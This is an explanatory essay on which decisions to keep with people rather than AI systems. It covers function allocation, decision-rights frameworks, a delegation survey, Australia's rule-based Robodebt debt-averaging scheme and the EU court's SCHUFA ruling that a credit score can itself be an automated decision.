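# Which decisions to keep away from AI systems, and how to limit requests to clear questions about data

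## What counts as a decision and what counts as a request for data

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, sort applications, recommend treatments and, increasingly, act for their users. Engineers and psychologists have long asked which jobs should go to people and which to machines, a problem they call function allocation. Its best-known early treatment is a 1951 report on air-traffic control. Common advice for using today's AI systems is to ask them clear questions that data can answer and let people make the decisions that matter.

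The advice covers both older software, such as a scoring formula, and *large language models*, which are AI systems that are trained on text and produce answers by predicting words.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the reasoning behind the advice has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Anyone with access to the records can check the answer to a clear question about data.
2. A person who finds an error in such an answer can correct it before anyone acts on it.
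3. Decisions involve values and accountability, which a machine cannot carry.
4. Therefore people should confine AI to clear questions about data and make the decisions themselves.

A *data request* is a request whose correct answer follows from named records and stated definitions, so someone can check the answer against them. For example, "How many invoices dated March 2026 are unpaid in the accounts ledger?" is a data request if someone has defined "unpaid". A *decision* is a choice among courses of action that someone can be asked to justify. A *consequential decision* is one that seriously affects a person's rights, health, income, liberty or safety, or that is hard to undo. A *reserved decision* is one that a law, treaty, policy or declaration permits only a person to make.

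Many questions are neither data requests nor decisions. "Will this customer pay next month?" is a factual question, but no record contains the answer yet. A system that answers it is making a prediction, which people can check only later, often after they have acted on it. The practical advice is least clear about such questions.

People who can check an AI system's answer may still not do so. Confirming the answer may take as long as finding it by hand, in which case checking would use up the time they saved by asking.

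### The four stages of a late-rent letter

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps to locate the decision by dividing a system's work more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Under this model, they should choose the degree mainly by how it affects operators' workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions.

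Suppose a letting agency manages a few hundred flats. A tenant owes £900 on 1 March and pays £600 on 3 March. On 12 March the agency wants to know what to do.

Acquiring information here means fetching the tenant's ledger. With language models, this step is often called *retrieval*, which means fetching records or passages from a named source and basing an answer on them. The agency can give the system *read-only access*, meaning credentials that let it look up data but not change it.

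Analysing the information means subtracting one figure from the other. The tenant is £300 short and eleven days late, and a clerk can confirm both from the ledger in a minute. The system can still report a payment that no source supports, which is a *fabrication* (often called a hallucination). The clerk may also have made an *ambiguous request*, one with two or more reasonable readings that give different answers. For example, whether "Who hasn't paid this month?" includes this tenant depends on whether part-payment counts as paying. Careful wording reduces the problem, as does *abstention*, in which the system declines to answer or asks for clarification first.

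Choosing how to respond is a decision rather than a request for data. The agency could send a reminder, offer a payment plan, start eviction proceedings or wait. It can't tell which is right from the ledger alone, because the tenant may have lost his job or may be withholding £300 over a boiler that has been broken since January. Whoever chooses can be asked to explain why, and eviction is a consequential decision.

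Carrying it out means sending the letter. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. It could run all four stages on a single instruction. The agency might keep a *human in the loop*, so that nothing goes out until a person approves it. Or it might put a *human on the loop*, so that the agent sends letters while a person watches and can stop it. Nobody can take back a letter the tenant has read, so a human on the loop protects only the tenants whose letters haven't been sent.

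If the manager instead sets a rule that every tenant more than seven days late gets a final notice, and the software applies it, the analysis determines who receives the notice. The manager made the real decision when she chose seven days, so nobody chooses anything on 12 March.

The choice can also move from one stage to another without any rule. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, distinguish performing an activity from holding authority over it. Whoever controls which options and evidence others see, they argue, can shape a decision without any right to approve it. They are writing about research teams, but the point also applies to the agency. A clerk who receives a list headed "tenants for final notice" has had most of the choosing done for her. They consider approval substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections,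 ask for further checks and overrule the recommendation, and they warn that it otherwise risks becoming a formality.

One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. A common measure of reviewers' behavior is the *override rate*, the share of machine outputs they reject or change. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own because it could equally result from an excellent system or an inattentive reviewer.

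### Fitts's list and the IBM line

Much of the current advice draws on two older texts. One is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report by ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts as editor. It contains what engineers now call the Fitts list, eleven statements about what people do better than machines and vice versa. The human strengths included detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling the right fact at the right moment, and judgement. Machines were better at fast, accurate deduction, but nobody had yet built one that could reason inductively.

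The list compares performance, so it can go out of date. The psychologists warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Machines now recognise patterns in speech and images well enough that parts of the human column, written in 1951, look dated.

The same chapter casts doubt on having a person check a machine's work. Henneman and colleagues argued that people are poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. A monitor who has lost track of the traffic, they added, cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They recommended that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that makes it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted in his foreword that readers might dispute this and that research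 could settle it. For the letting agency, the equivalent is software that blocks a notice when the balance is zero, instead of a clerk who skims three hundred letters on a Friday afternoon.

The other text is a single page, supposedly from an IBM training session in 1979. It argues that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Its origin is poorly documented. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet. The poster later confirmed that the page came from internal training in 1979 and reported that a flood destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing, who had looked into the page's origin, wrote to IBM's corporate archive, where a staff member searched the collection several times and found nothing. Branch offices apparently often produced material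 that never reached the archive. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, now opens with the sentence and credits it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", without an archive reference.

The line may well be genuine, but nobody should cite it as IBM policy. Its argument has a gap regardless of who wrote it, because it assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations routinely separate those two roles. For example, a director answers for choices her staff made while she was on holiday.

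### Criteria for sorting decisions

Proposals for dividing decisions between people and machines draw on six criteria: stakes, reversibility, ambiguity, checkability, accountability and value judgement.

A decision's stakes depend on whose losses count. Bonderud reports that Guy Pearce, a consultant, considers automated lending relatively low-stakes, because at worst the borrower defaults and the lender goes to court. Ordering patients on a waiting list is high-stakes, because a mistake could kill someone. The waiting-list example is sound, but the lending example counts only the lender's losses. An applicant whom the system wrongly refuses may lose a house.

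Reversibility is easier to apply. Zheng and colleagues would delegate routine, reversible actions broadly and require stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. An agency's apology does much more to remedy a mistaken reminder than to help a family that has already moved out.

Ambiguity and checkability are properties of the question itself. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Checkability is whether anyone can test the answer, how much effort that takes, and whether it can happen before or only after someone acts on the answer. Unambiguous questions are often easy to check, but a total over ten million records is unambiguous and no reviewer can confirm it by eye.

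In IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier separates decisions based on facts from those based on value judgements. He argues that if a machine were demonstrably better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, anyone would want the machine to do it. But people must keep decisions that have no single right answer, such as immigration policy or a dispute between a neighbour who wants to play music and one who wants quiet.

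A reader's comment under the essay suggests that a society might find deaths caused by self-driving cars less acceptable than the ones human drivers cause now, even if evidence showed that the self-driving cars kill fewer people. Accuracy is a question of fact, but deciding whether to adopt the more accurate tool also involves values.

Accountability asks who will answer for the result. Pearce's worry is that responsibility spread across a whole organisation often ends up with nobody.

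The criteria can conflict, so a checklist of them settles little. Reading a scan for a tumour is high-stakes, which favours a person, but it is a question of fact rather than value, which in Schneier's view favours whichever reader makes fewer mistakes. It is also not a data request as defined above, because the scan does not determine the answer.

### A matrix of ambiguity and risk

In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) reduce the list to two dimensions, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is "how clearly data determines the answer". Risk is the consequence of getting the decision wrong, including how hard it is to reverse. They wrote the briefing for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, which advises large companies, and took their examples from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents running in early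 2026.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended approach | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate and monitor | Turning marketers' requests into database queries |
| Consequential | Low | High | Manage for reliability | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Enable experiments | Drafting campaign ideas |
| Strategic | High | High | People lead, AI supports | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

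"Consequential" has a narrower meaning in this table than the usual one, since strategic decisions have serious consequences too.

The routine example follows the practical advice most closely. A marketer describes the customers she wants to reach, and an agent translates the description into an SQL database query that produces the audience. The time needed to create an audience fell by sixty per cent. The software acquires and analyses the data, but marketing teams still review the audiences and make the selection before they launch a campaign. The translation is the weak point, because if the marketer asks for "loyal customers" without defining loyalty, the agent has to pick a definition. A reviewer looking at a list of names may never notice which one it picked.

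Elsewhere in the matrix, Sebastian and colleagues disagree with the advice. They classify upgrading a customer's plan as risky but endorse automating it within guardrails, because having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving outcomes. One NZ's leaders set one absolute constraint, that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and the company uses it to decide which interactions need a human in the loop. Agents now resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app. Sebastian and colleagues also accept using AI to draft campaign ideas, a highly ambiguous task, because people can reject the bad drafts. Only strategic decisions stay firmly with people, and even that limit is shifting as One NZ introduces more and more closed-loop automation, in which systems act on their own readings, across its network agents.

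The matrix is a sensible way to arrange cases, but nobody has shown that companies that follow it make better decisions. Sebastian and colleagues built it from about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. They did not interview customers, and One NZ approved some of the material about the company. The sixty per cent figure measures time saved, not whether the audiences were right.

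### Reasons that better models weaken, and reasons they leave standing

Some arguments for keeping decisions away from AI rest on the fact that language models fabricate, misread requests and miscalculate. These are good reasons for caution about a particular system on a particular task, but they stop applying when the system improves, much as parts of the Fitts list did. Schneier gives the example of chess, where for a while a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, until the computer alone became stronger than the pair. Someone who objects to automated eviction notices only because the software makes mistakes ought to drop the objection once it makes fewer mistakes than the clerk.

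Other reasons, such as accountability, do not depend on accuracy. A tenant cannot sue a program, and an employer cannot dismiss one, however accurate it is. People hold each other accountable partly to change behaviour, and developers can change a model's behaviour by retraining or withdrawing it. But a tenant may also want reasons, an apology or compensation, and he will have to get those from a person or a company.

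This supports less than the IBM page claims. One NZ requires every agent it deploys to have a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes, which gives the customer someone to blame without requiring that person to make each decision. But the owner could become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish termed a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies the term to people who must approve decisions in systems that gave them no fair chance to intervene. A named owner therefore needs the power to change the system as well as responsibility for its outcomes.

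People will also need the right to contest decisions even if the AI system improves. A tenant may accept the arithmetic but dispute the seven-day rule, or argue that it should have an exception for someone in hospital. He needs a person who can hear his objection and reverse the outcome, but again, this doesn't necessarily require a person to make the original decision.

The remaining reason is consent. People may reasonably object to a machine deciding certain matters for them, even if it would decide well. Bonderud recommends that companies let customers opt out of AI-driven processes where possible. What people would agree to is an empirical question.

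### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each respondent judged one randomly drawn scenario per area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. For the main question, respondents rated how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

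Travel had the highest mean, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest mean, at 1.51, and almost a third of the answers there were "none". People were divided on personal finance, with 17.0 per cent of answers in favour of handing over the whole task and 18.7 per cent in favour of handing over nothing. Across all areas, only 15.0 per cent of answers were for complete automation and 16.0 per cent were for none, so most were for something in between.

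Trust in the agent predicted these preferences best. With other factors held constant, a one-point rise in trust went with a rise of about 0.47 points in desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they were willing to let the AI lead, had used AI for the same task before or expected savings, and wanted less if they worried about a less fulfilling life. Privacy concern had no independent association with desired automation, and neither did respondents' views of how far the task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about. That last result counts against the idea that people sort tasks by stakes but doesn't rule it out, because the model also adjusts for the area of life, which may capture the difference between booking a flight and getting help in distress.

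Respondents also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. Wheeler and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep authority at the points that matter. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. The counts support this interpretation less strongly. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 per cent were requests for help or guidance and 48.0 per cent were requests for the AI to do the task itself (an answer could count as both). Only 8.8 per cent explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say for a person. People who had answered "none" never saw the question, so the figure leaves out those most opposed to delegating.

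The respondents were imagining agents rather than using them, and 88.2 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. Their answers are even more limited as evidence of consent, because the scenarios concerned help with their own affairs. For example, someone who lets an agent book her flights has not agreed to let her landlord's agent decide whether to evict her.

### Four rival positions

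Under the data-only position, people make every decision. Others, including Sebastian and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, would let AI act where mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, and would tighten control as the potential harm grows. A third group would delegate any decision, even a grave one, if a trial shows that people end up better off. Sceptics doubt that human approval adds much safety under any of these schemes. The column in The Straits Times goes further, arguing that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no human control. Trials in courtrooms and screening clinics now offer some evidence relevant to that claim.

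## How Australia's Robodebt scheme turned tax data into debts

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's automated Robodebt programme compared welfare records with tax records and demanded repayment from people the government believed it had overpaid. It is a hard case for the advice to ask machines only clear questions about data, because the software did little more than answer such a question. It looked up a figure in a government record, did some simple arithmetic and passed on the resulting debt, which was often wrong even when the figure was correct.

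The software applied fixed rules written by officials and used no machine learning. The New Daily's *Department withheld robodebt advice* (2023) reports that Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied the technology for the later public inquiry, found no artificial intelligence in it, only a "relatively basic" automation system that could not learn from mistakes. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of a rigid "system of business rules". Unlike a language model, the software could not invent a source or misread a request.

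### What staff checked before 2015

People on Australian benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that paid them, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. Employers separately reported each worker's pay to the Australian Taxation Office. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, the welfare department sent recipients' identity details to the tax office, which could supply income information only after finding a high-confidence match in its own records. The department then compared the employer's figure with what the recipient had declared.

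A mismatch could mean that someone had hidden earnings, or that she had worked for part of the year and claimed benefit for the rest, since employers had to state only the financial year in which an employee worked. Staff therefore treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. According to the inquiry's overview, which barnoldlaw reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to provide more specific pay records. The department raised debts only after these steps. It averaged annual pay across fortnights only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched her actual income.

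### What the new scheme removed

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, proposed to extend this work to 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. It could do so only by removing most of the staff from the process.

| Step | Before 2015 | Online version, from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year | About 20,000 letters a week |
| Explaining a mismatch | An officer read the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient had to go online and explain it |
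| Finding the pay for each fortnight | The officer could demand records from the employer | The software averaged the employer's total unless the recipient supplied something better |
| Raising the debt | Followed an officer's enquiries | Automatic, with a possible 10 per cent penalty |

The department had been comparing the same two sets of records for years. Under the new scheme, a mismatch produced a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, because the predicted savings depended on avoiding contact with staff.

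Anyone who did not reply got a debt based on averaging, including people who had moved house and never saw the letter. Officials had reason to expect many people not to reply, because only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017, according to departmental figures in barnoldlaw's extract, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online version. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during that phase.

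### The right total in the wrong fortnights

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of a financial year, A$26,000 in total. She has no work in the other 13 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her employer reports the A$26,000 to the tax office, which passes the figure on. The software divides it by the 26 fortnights in the year and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.

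| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| Error | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 | A$0 |

Averaging makes her appear to have made 13 false reports and hidden A$13,000. The averaging errors cancel over the year, so checking the annual total doesn't reveal them. They still produce a debt, because she received benefit only in the fortnights when averaging overstated her pay.

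The size of her supposed debt depends on the benefit's rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that she can earn A$200 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents of it for every further dollar. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut each payment by A$400, so the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,200 over 13 fortnights. A 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to A$5,720, although she actually owes nothing.

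Averaging would have given the right answer if the woman in the example had earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, argued on Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings were unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours. They were especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Some people with averaged debts did owe money when the department recalculated them from other evidence, but the department could not tell these people apart from her using the averaged figure alone.

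"How much did her employer report paying her this year?" is a data request with a clear answer, A$26,000. But under the Social Security Act 1991, her entitlement depended on how much she earned in each fortnight. That is also a data request, but answering it requires her payslips, because the annual total doesn't show what she earned in each fortnight. Both questions are clear, unlike many plain-language questions to a database, but the officials used the answer to the first as if it answered the second.

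Checking the figure against its source would therefore only have confirmed it. Some recipients logged on, saw the correct employer and total, and confirmed them without being warned that the department would average the total and use it to raise a debt.

The retrieval had faults too. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Programmers could have fixed these faults, but the woman in the example would still have received her demand, because the question was wrong and the answer triggered action without a check.

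### Deanna Amato's file

The real case of Deanna Amato went much the same way. She sued the government in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) sets out the history of her file, largely from facts both sides had agreed on.

In 2012 Amato received A$2,882.20 in Austudy, a student benefit, for five fortnights. In March 2018 the department demanded repayment of A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10. It had averaged her annual pay from a café over the year and used that average instead of the earnings she had reported for each fortnight. The supposed debt was larger than the entire benefit because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received no benefit.

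She did not know about the debt. The department had sent eight letters to an old address, which she did not have to update because she was no longer receiving benefits, and she had not answered its calls. In September 2018 the department took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She found out the following January.

When Amato contacted the department, it carried out what it called a "quality compliance check". An officer noticed that the calculation started a fortnight too early, corrected the date and reduced the total demand to A$2,754.82, but did not change the averaging. The department used its legal powers to get information from her employer and her bank only after Amato sued. According to Victoria Legal Aid, it then put the overpayment at A$1.48 and cancelled the rest of the debt. According to the submissions, it decided she owed nothing.

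In November 2019 the government conceded that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that Justice Davies made the orders with both sides' consent, so the court never heard full argument. The government had announced days earlier that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

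### The government's case for the scheme

The government had a reasonable starting point. Some people had received more in benefits than they were entitled to, and employers' reports to the tax office were a cheap way to look for these overpayments. The 2015 budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records. Officials predicted gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first 866,857 reviews, or roughly A$1,270 per review. Ministers also presented the scheme as a matter of fairness to taxpayers. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

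The government elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which did not accept the reasoning behind the savings. Its overview, in barnoldlaw's extract, points out that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment. Officers had also already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, and had probably recovered most of the money there was to find.

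A more serious defence was that the department averaged income only as a last resort, after a recipient had been given a chance to provide better information. A departmental lawyer supported this view in a written advice in early 2017, but the inquiry noted that the advice cited no statute or court decision. As Victoria Legal Aid argued in Amato's case, a person's failure to respond does not turn an inaccurate calculation into evidence of a debt. At most, it would justify asking the employer, which the department had the power to do.

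Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had already warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The inquiry concluded that the statement about assessing income was false.

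The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people referred by the inquiry. It found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the watchdog for federal agencies. The Ombudsman had investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed using it. The Commission classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct, on the balance of probabilities, but said there was too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

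### What the scheme cost

According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. After its concession in 2019, it promised to cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to repay what it had wrongly recovered.

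In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that averaging broke the income rules in the Social Security Act and frequently gave inaccurate results. Justice Beach referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt demand. Some bereaved relatives and partners can now claim compensation.

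In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

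The government will also pay up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, which brings the total for the two settlements to as much as A$660.5 million, on top of the refunds. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the payments, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

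### Whether a human reviewer would have caught the error

A person approving every debt before the letter went out would probably have caught some of the duplicated employers and a few of the wrong dates, but would have been much less likely to catch the averaging.

In an earlier version of the scheme in 2015, before the online system started, the department's staff handled cases manually but still relied on the annual figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. An officer also handled Amato's case and corrected the smaller error.

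The officer had the employer's annual total, the averaged amounts and Amato's own fortnightly reports, but no payslips. Repeating the division would have given the same answer, and comparing the averages with her reports would only have shown the mismatch that had caused the file to be opened. A careful officer could have noticed that only Amato's reports covered the right fortnights, and that nothing in the file showed they were false. To act on this, the officer would have had to ask the employer for records or refuse to apply the programme's central rule. Staff before 2015 may have been no more perceptive, but their job included requesting those records. Without that power, a second signature would have added little. California's rules on denied care and firing raise the same question of what a reviewer can see and do.

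People who looked at the rule rather than the files caught the error. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services identified it in 2014, before the scheme produced any debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, as Beach notes, but the department kept using it.

Beyond human review of individual cases, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would have helped because an expert who read that the software divided annual pay by 26 could have found the flaw in every averaged debt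 without checking each case. But the lawyers had also found the flaw and the letters still went out, so an auditor would have needed the power to stop them.

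## The European ruling that a credit score can itself be a decision

In the Robodebt scheme, the same government department calculated and collected the debts. In consumer lending, a credit agency often calculates a score and a bank uses it to accept or refuse a customer, so each can claim that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case after the credit agency. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily enough on that score.

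A credit score is a prediction rather than the answer to a data request, so nobody can check it against the records before the bank acts on it.

### What Article 22 prohibits

The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, and it applies only if three conditions hold:

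1. There is a decision about the person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or finances.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects him or her to a similarly significant degree.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application.

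The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody complains, although the article is worded like a right that people have to claim. A company may still automate a decision in three cases: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person have a human step in, give their side of the case and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health, ethnicity and political opinions. People are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and its likely consequences for them.

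Article 22 therefore doesn't reserve lending decisions for people. A bank that qualifies for an exception can refuse loans automatically, as long as a customer who objects can reach a person afterwards.

If an officer signs every refusal, the bank can argue that the decisions weren't based "solely" on automated processing and that Article 22 therefore doesn't apply, even if she has never disagreed with the software.

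### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts her behaviour from how the group has behaved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score, which Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports as 85.96 per cent. It described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the actual decisions about contracts.

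OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's scoring could itself be a decision under Article 22, and the CJEU answered more than five years after her complaint.

The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning that could include the result of a calculation. The scoring clearly involved automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Relying on that finding, the CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is already a decision that significantly affects the person.

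Neither court put a number on "strongly" or "almost all". The CJEU accepted the finding about banks' behaviour without testing it, as it normally does with facts from a national court. A bank that refuses 99 per cent of low scorers surely meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 70 per cent does.

The ruling still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplied one. The relevant provision requires a recognised statistical method and forbids scores based only on addresses. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that it was enough, because it regulated how companies used scores and not how agencies produced them. In 2024 the German government proposed a new provision that would have covered both and barred agencies from using names, social-media data or bank transactions. The bill lapsed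 because parliament did not pass it before the early election of February 2025.

### The gap in protection, and what SCHUFA had right

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but would not have to explain it because it would have made no decision. The bank might owe OQ an explanation, but generally would not have the information to give one. Companies could then avoid the rules on automated decisions by dividing the work between them.

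This is a good reason to impose duties on the agency. It doesn't show that the agency chose to refuse the loan, and SCHUFA's defence was partly right about that. Suppose OQ's score was an accurate probability of repayment. Of 1,000 people with the same score, about 860 would repay and 140 would not. Whether a bank should lend to them depends on what it gains and loses:

- If it earns €100 on a loan that is repaid and loses €500 on one that is not, it makes an average profit of about €16 per loan.
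- If it loses €900 on each bad loan, it makes an average loss of about €40.

The sensible decision differs between the two cases even though the score is the same, and SCHUFA controls neither the profit nor the loss. The bank makes the real decision when it chooses the threshold, as the letting agency's manager did with her seven-day rule.

However, OQ had two possible complaints. If SCHUFA had recorded a debt that wasn't hers, she needed SCHUFA to correct it, and appealing to a bank officer who saw only "85.96" would not have helped. If the data were right but the threshold was unreasonable, she needed the bank to reconsider. Calling the score a decision gives her a claim against SCHUFA, and the bank's refusal may still come under Article 22 if it was automatic.

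Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that whether a score is a decision depends on what its buyer does with it. The same score could be a decision at a bank with a strict threshold, but not at one that considers it along with other evidence. This is awkward for the agency, which has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know whether a bank, an employer or an insurer will use the score, or how.

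He suggests, as one solution, treating every credit agency's score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are for. His approach would be easier to apply than the CJEU's test, because nobody would have to study the lender's habits first. But it would extend the word "decision" to scores that no lender ever looks at. Legislators could avoid this by requiring agencies to explain all scores, whether or not they count as decisions.

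### How to measure where the decision lies

The CJEU's test depends on how lenders behave, which a lender can measure from its own files. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold and a loan officer reviews each one, refusing 990 and approving 10. Her override rate is 1 per cent, and the 990 she refuses get the same result as if the software had refused them automatically.

That figure is incomplete without the applicants above the threshold. The table shows three invented banks, each with 1,000 applicants above it and 1,000 below.

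| Bank | Low scorers refused | High scorers refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 (99%) | 50 (5%) | 94 percentage points |
| B | 990 (99%) | 950 (95%) | 4 percentage points |
| C | 600 (60%) | 50 (5%) | 55 percentage points |

At Bank A, the score nearly determines the decision. Bank B has the same override rate for low scorers, but it refuses almost everyone, so the score makes little difference and the decision depends on whatever else the bank looks at. Bank C's officers approve 400 of the low scorers, so they exercise real discretion, but a low score still makes refusal twelve times as likely. It is hard to say whether Bank C "draws strongly" on the score.

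Even at Bank A, the override rate could be low because the scores are good, not because the officer is inattentive. The time she takes is a quick clue. If she gets through 1,000 files in two eight-hour days, she averages less than a minute on each and can't be investigating many of them.

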